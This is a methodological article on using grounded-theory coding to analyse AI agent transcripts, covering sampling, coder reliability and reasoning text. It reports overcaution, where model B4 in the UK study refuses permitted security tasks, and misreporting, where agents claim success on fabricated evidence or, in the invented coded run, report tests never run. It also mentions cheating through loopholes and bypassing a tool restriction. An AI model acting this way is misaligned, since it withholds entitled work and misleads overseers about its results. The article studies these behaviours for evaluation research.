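# Grounded-theory coding of AI agent transcripts: building theories of behaviour and checking coder reliability

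## What grounded theory is and why it is applied to agent transcripts

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps. It reads instructions, reasons in text, runs a command or calls another tool, reads the result, and continues until it stops or uses up its budget. The full record of a run is called a transcript (or a trace, trajectory or log) and can be hundreds of steps long. Grounded theory is a method from sociology for building an explanation from a close reading of records, without fixing a list of categories in advance. Since 2025, some AI researchers have used it to find out what agents do during a run.

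### What a pass rate leaves out

Most agent benchmarks report a pass rate, the share of tasks whose end result satisfies a set of tests. Two agents can have the same pass rate but fail for different reasons. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,794 runs by seven models on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and traced every failed run back to the error that decided it. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the same scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), each passed 40% of the tasks. But 80% of Claude's failures came from what they call epistemic errors, in which the agent had the information it needed and ignored, forgot or misread it. For Gemini the share was 58%, and the rest came from missing knowledge, weak execution and obstacles in the environment. A developer would therefore repair the two agents somewhat differently,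 though the size of the gap is rough because each percentage rests on only about fifty failed runs and both models date from 2025.

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, make a related comparison on a much larger scale, using 143,209 runs on software tasks. They compared all 60 pairs of agents that shared a scaffold and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed reliably on at least two of six workflow measures, which included the number of actions, the share spent exploring the code and the number of tests run. When they split a single agent's runs into halves and compared those, only 6.4% of the splits differed that much. Agents with nearly equal scores therefore did work in different ways. The study cannot establish whether they also fail in different ways, because its parser classifies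 commands and does not analyse the reasoning text.

Passing runs also vary in quality. *AgentLens* (2026) scored 1,136 passing runs by software agents and classified 122 as "Lucky Passes", in which a weak process happened to produce a correct patch. In *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, 51% of the successful runs contained a deviation from the path or a loop.

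All of these measures count something a researcher had already thought of counting. Grounded theory is meant for the earlier stage, when nobody yet knows what is worth counting.

### What a transcript contains

One of the runs that Zhao and colleagues print shows what the raw material looks like. GPT-5 was given the task of building a website inside a git repository. In its reasoning text at step 2, the agent proposes to locate the repository and change into it. The command that follows fails to change the directory, but it returns no output or error message. At step 6 the agent sets up a branch, again gets no output, and starts on the site. It writes pages in the wrong directory through step 22 without seeing an error. At step 23 it tries to stage the finished work, and git returns an error because the directory is not a repository.

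The transcript contains instructions, reasoning, commands and outputs in order, but no label for what went wrong at step 2. A reader has to supply one, and grounded theory is largely a disciplined way to do that.

### The procedures

The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss developed grounded theory while studying dying hospital patients and published it in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967). At the time, quantitative research had most of the prestige, and researchers usually tested theories taken from elsewhere. Glaser and Strauss argued that researchers could also build theory from close analysis of interviews and field notes. Corbin and Strauss (1990) later described the procedures in detail in *Grounded Theory Research*. They accept documents, letters and video tapes as data alongside interviews, so applying the method to agent transcripts is a small step.

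Open coding is the first reading. The coder picks out incidents, which are stretches where something seems worth naming, and gives each one a code, a short label made up to fit it. For step 2 of the website run, a coder might write "no check after empty output".

Constant comparison means comparing each new incident with earlier incidents and codes, and revising the codes that fit badly. In another run from Zhao and colleagues, the system reports that the program sudo is not found, and the agent concludes that it lacks permission for the task. The output was not empty this time, but the agent again drew a conclusion without verifying it. The coder may keep two codes or widen the old one to "no check after ambiguous output".

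Axial coding groups codes into categories and relates them by condition, action and consequence. Corbin and Strauss insist that a category needs more than a common heading for several codes. The researcher must also specify the conditions that give rise to the behaviour, how it is expressed and its consequences. In the example, the condition is an output that can be read two ways, the action is proceeding without checking, and the consequence is a long stretch of work in the wrong place.

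Theoretical coding, which Strauss and Corbin called selective coding, joins the categories into one explanation, often around a core category. One candidate explanation from these two runs is that agents keep building on an early assumption until something in the environment contradicts it, though two runs are far too few to support it.

A memo is a dated note in which the coder records why a code or category was created or changed, such as why the sudo incident got the same code as the empty output. Corbin and Strauss warn that researchers who skip memos and go straight from coding to writing lose much of the conceptual detail.

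In theoretical sampling, researchers choose the next material to study based on what their categories still leave unclear. In Corbin and Strauss's example, a researcher who notices that nurses' work varies in intensity goes to an intensive care unit and then to home care. The coder of the website run would look for runs in which a failed command prints a conspicuous error, to see whether the agent checks then.

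Saturation is the point at which further transcripts add nothing new to the categories. If twenty more runs with silent failures reveal no new condition or response, the coder can stop developing that category. Formal tests for saturation include counting the new categories found in each round of coding.

The steps in this list overlap. Corbin and Strauss want analysis to start with the first piece of data because the analysis determines what to collect next. They say that gathering most of the data beforehand violates the foundations of the method. Many agent studies, however, start from a completed set of runs.

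### Three schools, and whether coders should agree

Glaser and Strauss split over the method in 1990, when Strauss and Juliet Corbin published a textbook of techniques. Glaser responded with his own book in 1992. According to *Grounded Theory as a General Research Methodology*, published in the journal he founded, he regarded their version as a remodelled method that yielded "full conceptual description". Kathy Charmaz, who had learned from both men, then developed a third version. Rieger (2018) compares all three in *Discriminating among grounded theory approaches*. The differences affect how to interpret disagreement between coders, a question that every agent study with more than one coder faces.

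Glaser holds that theory emerges from the data. In his view, researchers should start with as few ideas as possible and delay reading the literature, and constant comparison removes any remaining personal bias. Rieger reports that, as a consequence, rigorous analyses of the same data should produce the same theory. On this view, disagreement between two coders is an error that more comparison should correct.

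Strauss and Corbin set out a procedure of open, axial and selective coding, with a standing set of questions about conditions, actions and consequences. Later editions of their book loosen the procedure and drop the term "selective coding". Glaser objected that such a framework forces the data into preconceived categories. Strauss and Corbin regard the resulting theory as one possible interpretation. This suggests that two teams could develop different codebooks (written lists of categories with definitions and rules) from the same raw transcripts without either having made a mistake. Coders who share a codebook should still mostly agree on which incidents fall under which category.

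Charmaz holds that researchers construct theories together with the people they study, and that the same data can probably support many theories. Her coding has an initial and a focused stage, and she uses axial coding only where it helps. In this approach, disagreement between coders is useful data because it reveals the assumptions each coder brought to the material. High agreement might show only that the coders trained together.

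These answers are inferences from each school's view of what a theory is. Rieger's table lists Glaser's criteria for a good study as fit, work, relevance and modifiability, and Charmaz's as credibility, originality, resonance and usefulness. Neither list includes agreement between coders, but agent researchers still tend to report a figure for it. Zhao and colleagues, for example, report values of Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, between 0.78 and 0.94, though qualitative researchers dispute the worth of such statistics. Researchers who rely on such a figure are in effect siding with Glaser or with Strauss and Corbin, and would do well to say so.

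### Neighbouring methods

Several other methods also label text, and the silent failure at step 2 shows how they differ. Content analysis, in its plainest form, records what is explicitly in the text, so anyone can check the result against the source. A researcher using it would count commands with empty output and how often a check followed. Thematic analysis sorts material into recurring themes, so a researcher might put the incident under "unfounded confidence", with quotations from several runs. It isn't tied to a particular theoretical framework, and its final product can be a good set of themes. A researcher using grounded theory would use the count and the theme if they helped, then choose further runs to find out under what conditions the behaviour appears and what follows from it.

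A coder can instead start with a ready-made taxonomy, such as the fourteen failure modes that MAST lists for multi-agent systems, and assign each incident to one of its categories. This is fast and makes studies comparable, but it limits in advance what the coder can find. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from transcripts of ALFWorld, a simulated household. The existing taxonomy had categories for invalid and impossible actions but none for an agent that produces no action when the task requires one.

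*Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (Pi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general way to classify studies, by how far the output goes beyond the text (description, categories, interpretation or theory) and by what structure it claims (a static map, a sequence of stages, causes or feedback). Of the 300 papers it classifies, 69 automate qualitative analysis. Most of these claim static maps or stages, and few reach causes. The sample was hand-picked, so these proportions may not represent the wider literature.

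### Grounded theory in name

Agent papers follow much the same pattern. *AgentRx* (2026) cites Glaser and Strauss. Its annotators code failures openly until new transcripts reveal no new kinds of failure, then freeze the category definitions and apply them to the remaining runs. They also mark the critical failure step, the first failure from which the agent does not recover. This work is careful and uses open coding and saturation, but it produces a frozen list of categories and a set of labelled runs. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) goes through stages it calls open, axial and selective coding, and also ends with a failure taxonomy. *BankerToolBench* (2026) uses the terminology even more loosely. Its "axial coding" is a call to a language model that sorts each description into one of several fixed categories, which is nearly the opposite of what Strauss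 and Corbin meant.

Corbin and Strauss complained in 1990 that researchers claimed to use grounded theory after following only some of its procedures, so the practice is older than language models. Partial use is sometimes enough, since a benchmark may need only a stable list of failures. It becomes a problem when a paper presents its list as an explanation, because a taxonomy can show that 30% of failures were of one kind without showing what caused them. Lu and colleagues are an exception to this partial use. Their automated pipeline, run on more than 7,500 transcripts, also produces a core category and an account of how the other categories relate to it.

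### How agents differ from interviewees

Lu and colleagues give three reasons for applying grounded theory to agents: it can pick up behaviour nobody predicted, it has a criterion for stopping, and every claim can be traced to particular passages. Another possible reason is that grounded theory was designed to study processes that unfold over time, as an agent's run does. But its inventors meant it for studying people, and agents differ from people in ways that make the method more effective in some respects and less effective in others.

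A researcher can restart an agent on the same task as often as the budget allows, whereas no interviewee can give the same interview twice from the same starting point. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), 28% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure within the first three attempts, so a single transcript is weak evidence of how an agent handles a task. But two runs that start the same and end differently make an unusually clean comparison, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) includes a measure of the exact point at which such runs first diverge. Rerunning agents also helps with theoretical sampling, because a coder can set up a condition that no existing transcript shows.

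Agent transcripts also produce much more material to code. A sociological study typically works through several hundred incidents, while Zhao and colleagues had more than 63,000 steps to annotate. They used a language model to draft the labels, which two human annotators then checked and finalized. Badertdinov and Golubev had eighty times as many runs and used a parser instead of reading them closely. Anyone who codes agent transcripts by hand is coding a small sample and has to justify how they chose it.

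The hardest difference concerns the agent's reasoning text, which reads like a person thinking aloud. A coder used to interviews will be inclined to treat it as testimony, but it may not report what produced the next command. Zhao and colleagues found that in 26% of failed runs the agent claimed success on fabricated evidence, mostly from the point at which the run had become unrecoverable. This finding concerns false claims about results and is only indirect evidence about reasons, but it justifies caution. Corbin and Strauss built the method on the assumption that actors perceive their options and choose among them. A coder of transcripts can keep their scheme of condition, action and consequence without that assumption. For example, anyone can verify the code "no check after empty output" in the record, while "believes it is inside the repository" may be true but needs evidence beyond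 the agent's own words.

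## Choosing and preparing the transcripts

Reading transcripts is slow. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026) spent about 20 minutes on each customer-service run and 30 on each data-analysis run, even though they only reviewed errors that a judge model (a language model that labels transcripts) had already flagged. At half an hour each, a thousand transcripts would take one person 500 hours. Most studies therefore code a sample, and researchers should use their research question to decide which runs to include and how finely to divide them.

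### The unit of analysis

The unit of analysis is the piece of transcript that a coder labels and counts as one case.

| Unit | What it covers | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | Everything from the instructions to the last message | Did the agent ever attempt the task? |
| Episode | Consecutive steps with one trigger or purpose | What does the agent do after a tool returns an error? |
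| Step | One turn of reasoning, action and output | Where does the chain of errors in a failed run begin? |
| Span | A phrase or a few lines within a step | Does the action match the plan stated just before it? |

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, used the whole run as the unit for classifying refusals, because a model may refuse at first and comply later. Zhao and colleagues needed the step as their unit because they wanted to know where the errors began in each of 1,184 failed runs. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, used the span. Their tool splits every turn into observation, thought and action, then labels phrases in the thought and the action separately. Episodes are harder to use because the log doesn't mark where they start and end. The coder needs a written rule, such as "starts at the error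 message and ends when the command succeeds or the agent turns to something else".

Counts depend on whether the unit is the instance or the run. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, counted 449 instances in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, against its instructions. These occurred in 128 of 140 runs. The instance count alone doesn't show whether the violations were concentrated in a few runs or spread across most of them.

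Small units can also exaggerate the amount of evidence, because the steps of one run depend on each other. An agent that repeats the same refusal 400 times in a run counts as one case of refusing a task. But coders can later combine span labels into labels for steps and runs, and they can't break a whole-run label down the same way. Coding the smaller unit is therefore safer if time allows, though any statistics should use the run as the unit.

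### Random, stratified and theoretical samples

In a simple random sample, every run in the corpus has the same chance of selection. The share of sampled runs that show a behaviour then estimates its prevalence, and the researcher can calculate the margin of error. That margin is wide for samples small enough to read by hand. If 6 of 30 runs show the behaviour, the 95% interval goes from about 10% to 37%. If none do, the true share could still be close to 10%.

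A stratified sample divides the corpus into groups, for instance by model, task or outcome, and draws at random from each, which guarantees that small groups appear. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) took 30 random runs for each of three models on each of ten scenarios and read all 900. Each combination of model and scenario had roughly 240 runs, so every run had about the same chance of selection and the pooled figures need no correction.

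Groups are usually less even than that, and the researcher then has to weight them. If group *h* contains *N_h* of the *N* runs in the corpus, and a share *p_h* of its coded runs show the behaviour, the estimate for the whole corpus is

prevalence = Σ (*N_h* / *N*) × *p_h*

One of the corpora that Lu and colleagues used has 167 successful and 1,833 failed runs of the coding agent SWE-agent. Suppose a coder reads 50 of each and finds an unchecked edit in 10 of the successes and 30 of the failures. That is 40% of the runs read, but this figure is too low for the whole corpus because successes make up half the sample but only 8.35% of the corpus. Weighting each group by its share of the corpus gives an estimate of 0.0835 × 20% + 0.9165 × 60%, or about 57%.

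Theoretical sampling selects transcripts to fill gaps in the categories, not to represent the corpus. Dubois and colleagues list several good places to look: runs that hit a token limit, runs that passed in suspiciously few steps, tasks on which repeated attempts gave different results, and cases where an agent solved a hard task and failed an easier one. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has only about a 40% chance of appearing in a random sample of 50, so a targeted search can save a lot of reading. But its frequency among the chosen runs can't be used to estimate its frequency in the corpus, because the coder chose them for being likely to show it.

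The benefit of targeted sampling for discovery is less clear than textbooks suggest. Lu and colleagues compared four ways of feeding SWE-agent runs to their automated coding pipeline: at random, stratified by content similarity, weighted towards typical runs, and chosen based on the current codebook. None was consistently best. Random sampling reached saturation in the fewest batches, while choosing by codebook was slower but left fewer categories supported by only a few cases. However, they tested only one corpus, and their coder was a language model, which can read a run for less than four cents. A person who can read only 60 runs has more reason to choose them carefully.

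One sample rarely works for both developing categories and counting them, partly because of how the runs are selected and partly because the codebook keeps changing during discovery. The coder reads the fifth run without categories that exist by the fortieth, so counts from the two aren't comparable. The cleaner design is to explore with the most informative runs, freeze the codebook, and then draw a fresh random or stratified sample for counting.

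Samples also shrink when money or time runs out, and researchers should then report how the coded part compares with the rest. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) is a good example. Its annotator, a language model, completed only 96 records. The paper compares median run length in the sample and the corpus for the two main groups (33 against 32.5 steps, and 9 against 10), and reports that the third group is small and skewed towards short runs. The similar medians in the two main groups rule out an obvious bias in run length, but they don't prove that the coded runs are similar to the rest in behaviour.

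### What failed runs leave out

Reading only failed runs, as many studies do, is a reasonable way to list things to repair but a poor way to explain failure. A coder who finds unchecked assumptions in most failed runs can't connect them with failure without knowing how common they are in successful ones. Roig read both successful and failed runs. In one of his scenarios, the agent has to create files in a directory that doesn't exist yet. An agent may wrongly assume that the directory exists, get an error, create it and pass. It makes the same initial assumption as an agent that fails, but it recovers from the error.

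Successful runs also hide problems. *AgentLens* found that lucky passes made up between 0.5% and 23.2% of successes, depending on the model, so someone who skips the successes may miss a large difference between agents. In *Willful Disobedience*, 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score broke at least one procedural rule. Some breaches were trivial, but others, such as doing arithmetic in prose instead of calling the required calculator, could easily have produced a wrong answer. Cheating is the most serious case, because a run in which the agent exploited a loophole looks like a success. CAISI, a US government centre, describes in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* how it used transcript review to find and fix such cases in its own tests.

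### Preparing the files

Logs from different scaffolds have different layouts, and a coder who has to relearn the layout for every agent will code them inconsistently. Researchers usually convert all runs to one format. *AgentLens*, for example, accepts logs in a shared format called ATIF and turns each step into a record of the tool, the target file, the lines affected and the position in the run. Conversion can lose detail, so the raw log should stay available. Every step needs a permanent number before anyone cuts or filters the file. Lu and colleagues store each code with its location and a short verbatim quotation, so a second reader can check it in seconds.

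Dubois and colleagues advise removing incomplete runs at this stage. That makes sense when a server went down, but an agent can also crash its own environment, and removing such a run discards the behaviour that caused the crash. Researchers can avoid this by finding out why a run is incomplete before removing it.

Long runs have to be split, which can put a cause in one part and its effect in another. In the website run described earlier, the agent failed to change directory at step 2 and saw no error until step 23. A coder who received only steps 20 to 40 would code a git problem. Lu and colleagues split runs into chunks of 50 messages and carry a memo from each chunk to the next. They found that chunk size made no qualitative difference as long as the chunk and memo fitted into the model's context. Human coders can do the same, keeping the task instructions in view throughout. Because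 the memo will carry an early misreading into the coding of later chunks, a coder should return to the earlier steps before settling on an explanation.

The coder also has to separate faults in the environment from the agent's behaviour. Missing packages, timeouts, truncated tool output and ambiguous instructions can all make a capable agent fail. Dubois and colleagues recommend dealing with these first because they confound any measurement of the agent. The log doesn't always show whether the environment or the agent was at fault, so *CodeTracer* (2026) gave its annotators access to the execution environment so they could try doubtful cases themselves. Separate fields for the environment and the agent work better than one label, because a single step can involve both. For example, a step might have "package missing" in the environment field and "retries the same import six times" in the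 agent field.

### Hiding the outcome and the model

A coder who knows that a run failed will look for the mistake, and will probably find one. The best recent evidence for this comes from judge models. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gave four judge models the full transcript and tools to inspect the finished work, then added one false sentence stating that an expert had already found the run a success or a failure. The sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts the judges had got right without it. In most cases where a Claude judge accepted the false claim, it had first investigated and reached the correct conclusion. On four of the five datasets, a false claim of failure did more damage than a false claim of success. The experiment tested false notes rather than true outcome labels, and models rather than people, but there is no obvious reason why a human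 coder would be immune.

Seeing later steps influences judgement too. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a judge model ranked the actions in each of 167 runs (2,849 actions in total) by how much progress they made, first seeing only what came before each action and then seeing the whole run. On average, an action moved 3.3 places between the two rankings. These shifts aren't simply bias, because in one household task the full run made clear that earlier steps had been necessary for heating a mug. Coders should judge whether an action was sensible, given what the agent had seen, without reading the later steps, but they need those steps to judge whether the action mattered to the result. A study that asks both questions should have coders make two passes and record their first set of codes before seeing the rest of the run.

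Researchers hide several kinds of information from coders. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), annotators of agents' explanations saw only labels such as "Agent A", which did not refer to the same model across tasks. In *ParanoiaEval* (2026), two experts could not see each other's decisions or the judge model's, and they recorded task completion separately from behaviour. For *FeatureArc* (2026), the first author coded a stratified sample without seeing the labels that language models had assigned.

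Coders cannot always be blinded to a run's outcome or to the model that produced it. The last few messages often reveal the outcome, and the prose style can reveal the model. Some codes, such as the critical failure step, can only be applied by a coder who knows that the run failed. Where blinding is impossible, the researcher can still report what coders knew.

### The UK study of 6,390 transcripts

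In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published an early large case study, *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts*. Its researchers ran nine models from two developers on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, security puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string. Each model attempted each task ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts, most of them between 100 and 800 messages long. The models date from February 2024 to May 2025 and are identified only by letter and number. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

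The team wanted to know whether such figures reflected what the models could do. They first read a selection of failed runs from ten tasks, then measured the length and composition of all the transcripts. Finally, they searched for particular features using keywords and a language model. The model checked one message at a time, which had proved more reliable than giving it whole transcripts.

The most serious problem concerned model B4. About 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and in those, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually entered the refusal into the tool meant for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. B4's pass rate therefore understated what it might have been able to do, by an unknown amount. For B5, 10% of transcripts contained a refusal and 31% a warning about the developer's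 usage policy. (The institute's shorter summary, UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, attributes its similar figures to two different agents.)

On the ten unsolved tasks that the team scanned, 20–60% of the messages from three other models, B1, B2 and B3, declared the task impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do. The scaffold expected a tool call in every message, but fewer than 75% of these models' messages contained one. Two reasoning models from the other developer hardly used their reasoning mode, even though the team had set it to "high".

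If the team had gone straight to coding behaviour, B4's refusals would have filled a large part of the codebook, and the team might have applied a category such as "lacks persistence" to a model that never started. The study is less useful as a source of prevalence figures. The researchers acknowledge that the manual reading would have benefited from a tighter protocol, which they suggest could include a sampling procedure to bound how common a feature is. They scanned only a subset of runs and spot-checked the scanner's output. The models are also old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the checks are still worth copying.

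### The seven-step guide

Dubois and colleagues at UK AISI, CAISI, the evaluation organisation METR and several other institutions later turned this kind of experience into a general procedure. They illustrate it with an investigation of unexpectedly low scores on security tasks.

1. **Define the purpose.** State a broad question and learn how the evaluation was set up, including its scoring, tools, limits and prompts. In the example, the question is whether the scores can be trusted.
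2. **Prepare a database of logs.** Standardise the format, remove unusable runs and sensitive data, and add missing information. The example ends up with 1,247 transcripts from four models.
3. **Explore the logs.** Read some transcripts in full and others only at the start and end, then use summary statistics, keyword searches or a language model to cover more ground. The researchers noticed agents declining steps as "too dangerous".
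4. **Refine the question.** Turn it into signals that someone can point to in a transcript. "Why did the agent fail?" becomes "Are task failures due to refusals?", with explicit refusals and evasions as the signals.
5. **Develop a scanner**, an automated method for finding the signal. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed refusals in other words, so the researchers wrote instructions for a language model with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.
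6. **Validate the scanner** against labels from people who have not seen its output.
7. **Use the results**, either to flag runs that need repair or as data for statistical analysis.

The first four steps fit a grounded-theory study well, particularly reading transcripts before making the question precise. The later steps fit less well because a scanner looks for a signal the researcher has already defined, whereas a grounded-theory coder at that stage is still deciding what the signals are. The guide partly allows for this by suggesting an "other" category for unexpected cases. It also acknowledges that much of its advice comes from informal experiments and anecdote, so its recommendations on matters such as chunking are a starting point to test.

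### Reasoning text as evidence

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives good reasons not to treat an agent's reasoning text as a reliable account of what drove its actions. The text can leave out important influences. In a result that *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites, models that used a hint mentioned it in fewer than 20% of cases. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) notes that agents' plans and their reasons for using tools can be after-the-fact justifications. An agent may also state a risk correctly and then take the forbidden action anyway, and *Mind the GAP* defines a measure of this pattern.

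The text still has value because it is part of the agent's output, and a mismatch between words and actions is itself a finding. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, Lu and colleagues' pipeline produced the category "signaled-but-unrealized shifts", in which the agent announces a new plan but carries on as before. A coder who treats the announcement as a change of plan will miss this mismatch.

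*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) separates an agent's reasoning, the decision it states at the end of that reasoning, and its action. The agents mostly did what they had decided, but their decisions often didn't follow from their reasoning. The measured rate of mismatch between decision and action varied about tenfold depending on whether the researchers extracted the decision with a crude phrase search or from an explicit tag. A codebook with a category for such mismatches therefore has to define what counts as a stated decision.

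Models also differ in how much they write. In the UK study, more than 75% of B5's visible commentary messages were empty, while A1, B2 and B3 wrote at length. Any code that depends on stated plans will appear more often in models that write more, regardless of how they behave.

The practical solution is to record four things separately: what the agent said, what it did, what the environment returned and what the coder infers. For step 2 of the website run, the first three entries are a proposal to enter the repository, a command that failed to do so, and an empty output. "Believes it is inside the repository" belongs in the fourth because it is an inference. Similarly, if an agent reads a refund policy and then refuses a refund, the transcript shows only that the policy was available to it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) distinguishes this observable support from internal reliance, where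 the agent uses the evidence. It reports that agents sometimes still acted when researchers withheld the decisive evidence. To claim that the policy caused the refusal, a researcher would have to remove the policy and run the agent again.

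## Open coding a transcript step by step

The invented transcript below is short enough to code in full. In it, a user tells a coding agent that a test in `tests/test_dates.py` fails and asks it to fix the date parser. The test expects 03/04/2025 to be read as 3 April, but the parser reads it as 4 March because it tries the month-first format before the day-first one.

### An invented run, coded

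| Step | Evidence | Code | Memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `cat src/date_parser.py` returns "No such file or directory" | opens a guessed path | The user gave the path of the test but not of the parser. |
| 2 | `grep -rn "def parse_date" .` returns `lib/dates.py:12` | searches after a failed guess | Recovers from step 1 at once. |
| 3 | `cat lib/dates.py` shows `for f in "%m/%d/%Y", "%d/%m/%Y":` | reads the parser before editing | The fault is visible here to anyone who knows what the test expects. The agent hasn't opened the test. |
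| 4 | Reasoning: "This is probably a timezone problem." | names a cause without seeing the test fail | A guess, as in step 1, but no error contradicts it. Does a check follow? |
| 5 | Adds `TZ = timezone.utc` to `lib/dates.py` | edits on an unchecked guess | No check. Keep separate from step 4, since an agent could guess and then test. |
| 6 | `python -c "import lib.dates"` returns "NameError: name 'timezone' is not defined" | checks that the edited file loads | A real check of a narrow point, so the agent does check some things. |
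| 7 | Adds the missing import; the same command returns no error | repairs the file after an error | Step 2 also followed an error message. Recode both as "corrects course after an explicit error". |
| 8 | `ls tests` returns `test_currency.py test_dates.py` | lists the tests | The right file is in the output, and the user had already named it. |
| 9 | `pytest tests/test_currency.py` returns "4 passed" | runs a test unrelated to the change | Nothing in the transcript explains the choice of file. |
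| 10 | Reasoning: "Tests pass, so the fix works." | takes an unrelated pass as confirmation | Like step 4, a conclusion that no error message contradicts. |
| 11 | `git commit -m "Fix date parsing"` returns "1 file changed" | commits an unconfirmed fix | Someone who reads only the commit history will think the bug is gone. |
| 12 | Final message: "I fixed the parser and ran the date tests. They pass." | reports a check it did not run | No command in steps 1–11 runs `test_dates.py`. Motive unknown. |

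The evidence column holds only what the agent wrote or did and what it received in response. The coder wrote the memos in order without reading ahead, so the memo at step 4 ends in a question. The coder revised the code for step 2 only on reaching step 7, a small-scale example of constant comparison.

By step 10, the comparisons suggest that this agent corrects mistakes that produce an error message and leaves the others alone. One invented run is no evidence for this, but the coder can use the idea to choose what to read next, such as a run in which the unrelated test fails.

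Holton, in *The Coding Process and Its Challenges*, recommends this kind of line-by-line start. She tells coders to keep asking what is actually happening in the data and what category an incident indicates, and to stop and write a memo whenever an idea comes. She also insists that researchers do their own coding, because coding is where they get their ideas. But a memo has to add something to the code. In one long annotation printed in *AgentRx*, for one failure after another, the field for why the failure belongs in its category repeats the sentence in the field for what went wrong, so a later reader can't tell from it why the coder chose that category over similar ones.

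### Writing a usable code

Charmaz (2006), in *Constructing Grounded Theory*, says a code should sum up a piece of data and begin to account for it. Her codes are mostly "-ing" phrases set beside the lines of an interview. For example, where a woman with lupus recounts a telephone quarrel with her daughter, the codes include "Receiving second-hand news" and "Explaining lack of disclosure". Verbs keep attention on what happens, and the codes in the table use the present tense for the same reason.

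*Coding in Classic Grounded Theory* recommends codes of only one or two words, such as "minimizing". That is usually too short for an agent's run. "Testing" would fit step 6, step 9 and a proper run of the date tests equally well, but the differences between them are what make the transcript interesting. It is worth adding a few words about the circumstances to distinguish them.

Beginners often write codes that are too literal. "Calls grep" accurately describes step 2, but a script could produce that label for every run in the corpus, and the same label would cover both routine searches and those that help the agent recover from a wrong guess. A better code also describes what the action does in the run, such as "searches after a failed guess".

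Other codes are too broad. "Bad planning" could cover steps 1, 4, 5 and 9, and two coders would soon disagree about whether it covers step 11. It also gives a developer nothing specific to fix. *AI Evals*, a guide on hamel.dev, has an example from product reviews. Users complain about "lag", a language model files the complaints under "performance issues", and the team never notices that slow responses are a recurring problem. For step 4, "names a cause without seeing the test fail" is better because a second reader can check the transcript for that test run. If a coder can't say which lines would show that a code is wrong, they should rewrite the code.

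How abstract a code should be depends partly on the stage of coding. *How to do a grounded theory study*, a worked example from dental practices, reports Charmaz's advice to code quickly and stay close to the data. Holton wants codes to be concepts, but her own doctoral research began with 155 codes, several of them highly descriptive or repetitive. Over the next two years she arrived at a list of 57, which kept only 13 of the originals. For example, "Feeling Energized" and "Playful Participation" both became "Igniting Passions". A literal code does little harm if the coder expects to replace it. With agents, the greater risk comes later, when the coder chooses abstract codes, because the abstract words that come to mind most easily are from human psychology.

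### Codes that name a motive

A coder might label step 12 "lies about testing". The transcript shows that the final message claims a test run that never took place. But a lie also requires an intent to mislead, and several other explanations fit the same twelve steps. The agent may have repeated its own loose statement at step 10 that "tests pass". It may have confused the two test files, or training may have led it to usually finish with a cheerful report of passing tests. These explanations would need different fixes, but the label "reports a check it did not run" is correct under all of them.

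Motive words also distort later analysis. A category called "deception" would group step 12 with a run in which the agent's reasoning sets out a plan to hide something, and any count would mix the two. Even careful researchers use such words. The title *Willful Disobedience* implies a will, but its abstract describes violations of rules taken from the agent's prompt. Coders in *AgentRx* write that an assistant "mistakenly believes" it can cancel part of an order, but they could see only that it cancelled the whole order to remove one garden hose.

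Sociologists also encounter misleading accounts from people. Charmaz describes elderly and ill people whose written logs gave a false picture of their present lives. She read the logs as their preferred images of themselves, "not outright lies". Because she had spent a long time in the setting, she could look for reasons for the mismatch. A transcript coder has no equivalent background knowledge of the agent.

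Intentional language can still be justified. In another *AgentRx* run, an assistant tries to remove items from an order with a tool that only exchanges them. It first calls the tool without a replacement item, which is invalid, and four steps later it offers the item as a replacement for itself. The coder wrote that the assistant "tries to bypass" the restriction. This wording shows that the two calls serve the same goal, which "submits the same item twice" would not. The actions support that reading, because the agent met an obstacle and changed its method but kept its goal. Neutral wording can also leave out stated intent. If the reasoning before step 12 had read "the user won't check, so I'll say the date tests ran", a coder who recorded only an unperformed check would have missed the most important line in the run.

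A workable rule is to name a purpose in a code only when the coder can quote the agent stating it or point to a pattern of steps that is hard to explain otherwise. Even then, "states a plan to conceal" is safer than "deceives". Other suspicions belong in the memo, preferably with a way to test them. For step 12, the researcher could rerun the task with a note that the user will repeat the date tests, and see whether the false claim becomes rarer. *AgentRx* applies a stricter standard in one of its automated checks, instructing the judge model, "Do not infer intent beyond explicit statements." Applied to human coding, that rule would exclude the bypass example, but it's a sensible default for a single step.

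### Three coders and two passes

*AgentRx*, a 2026 paper from Microsoft Research, is among the most fully documented examples of open coding on agent transcripts. It covers 170 failed runs, up from 115 in an earlier edition described in Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*. The categories came from 125 of the runs: 39 from a GPT-4o shop assistant on the benchmark τ-bench, 42 from Flash, which troubleshoots cloud incidents, and 44 from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web and handle files. The other 45 came from two earlier collections, MAST and Who&When, and were held out.

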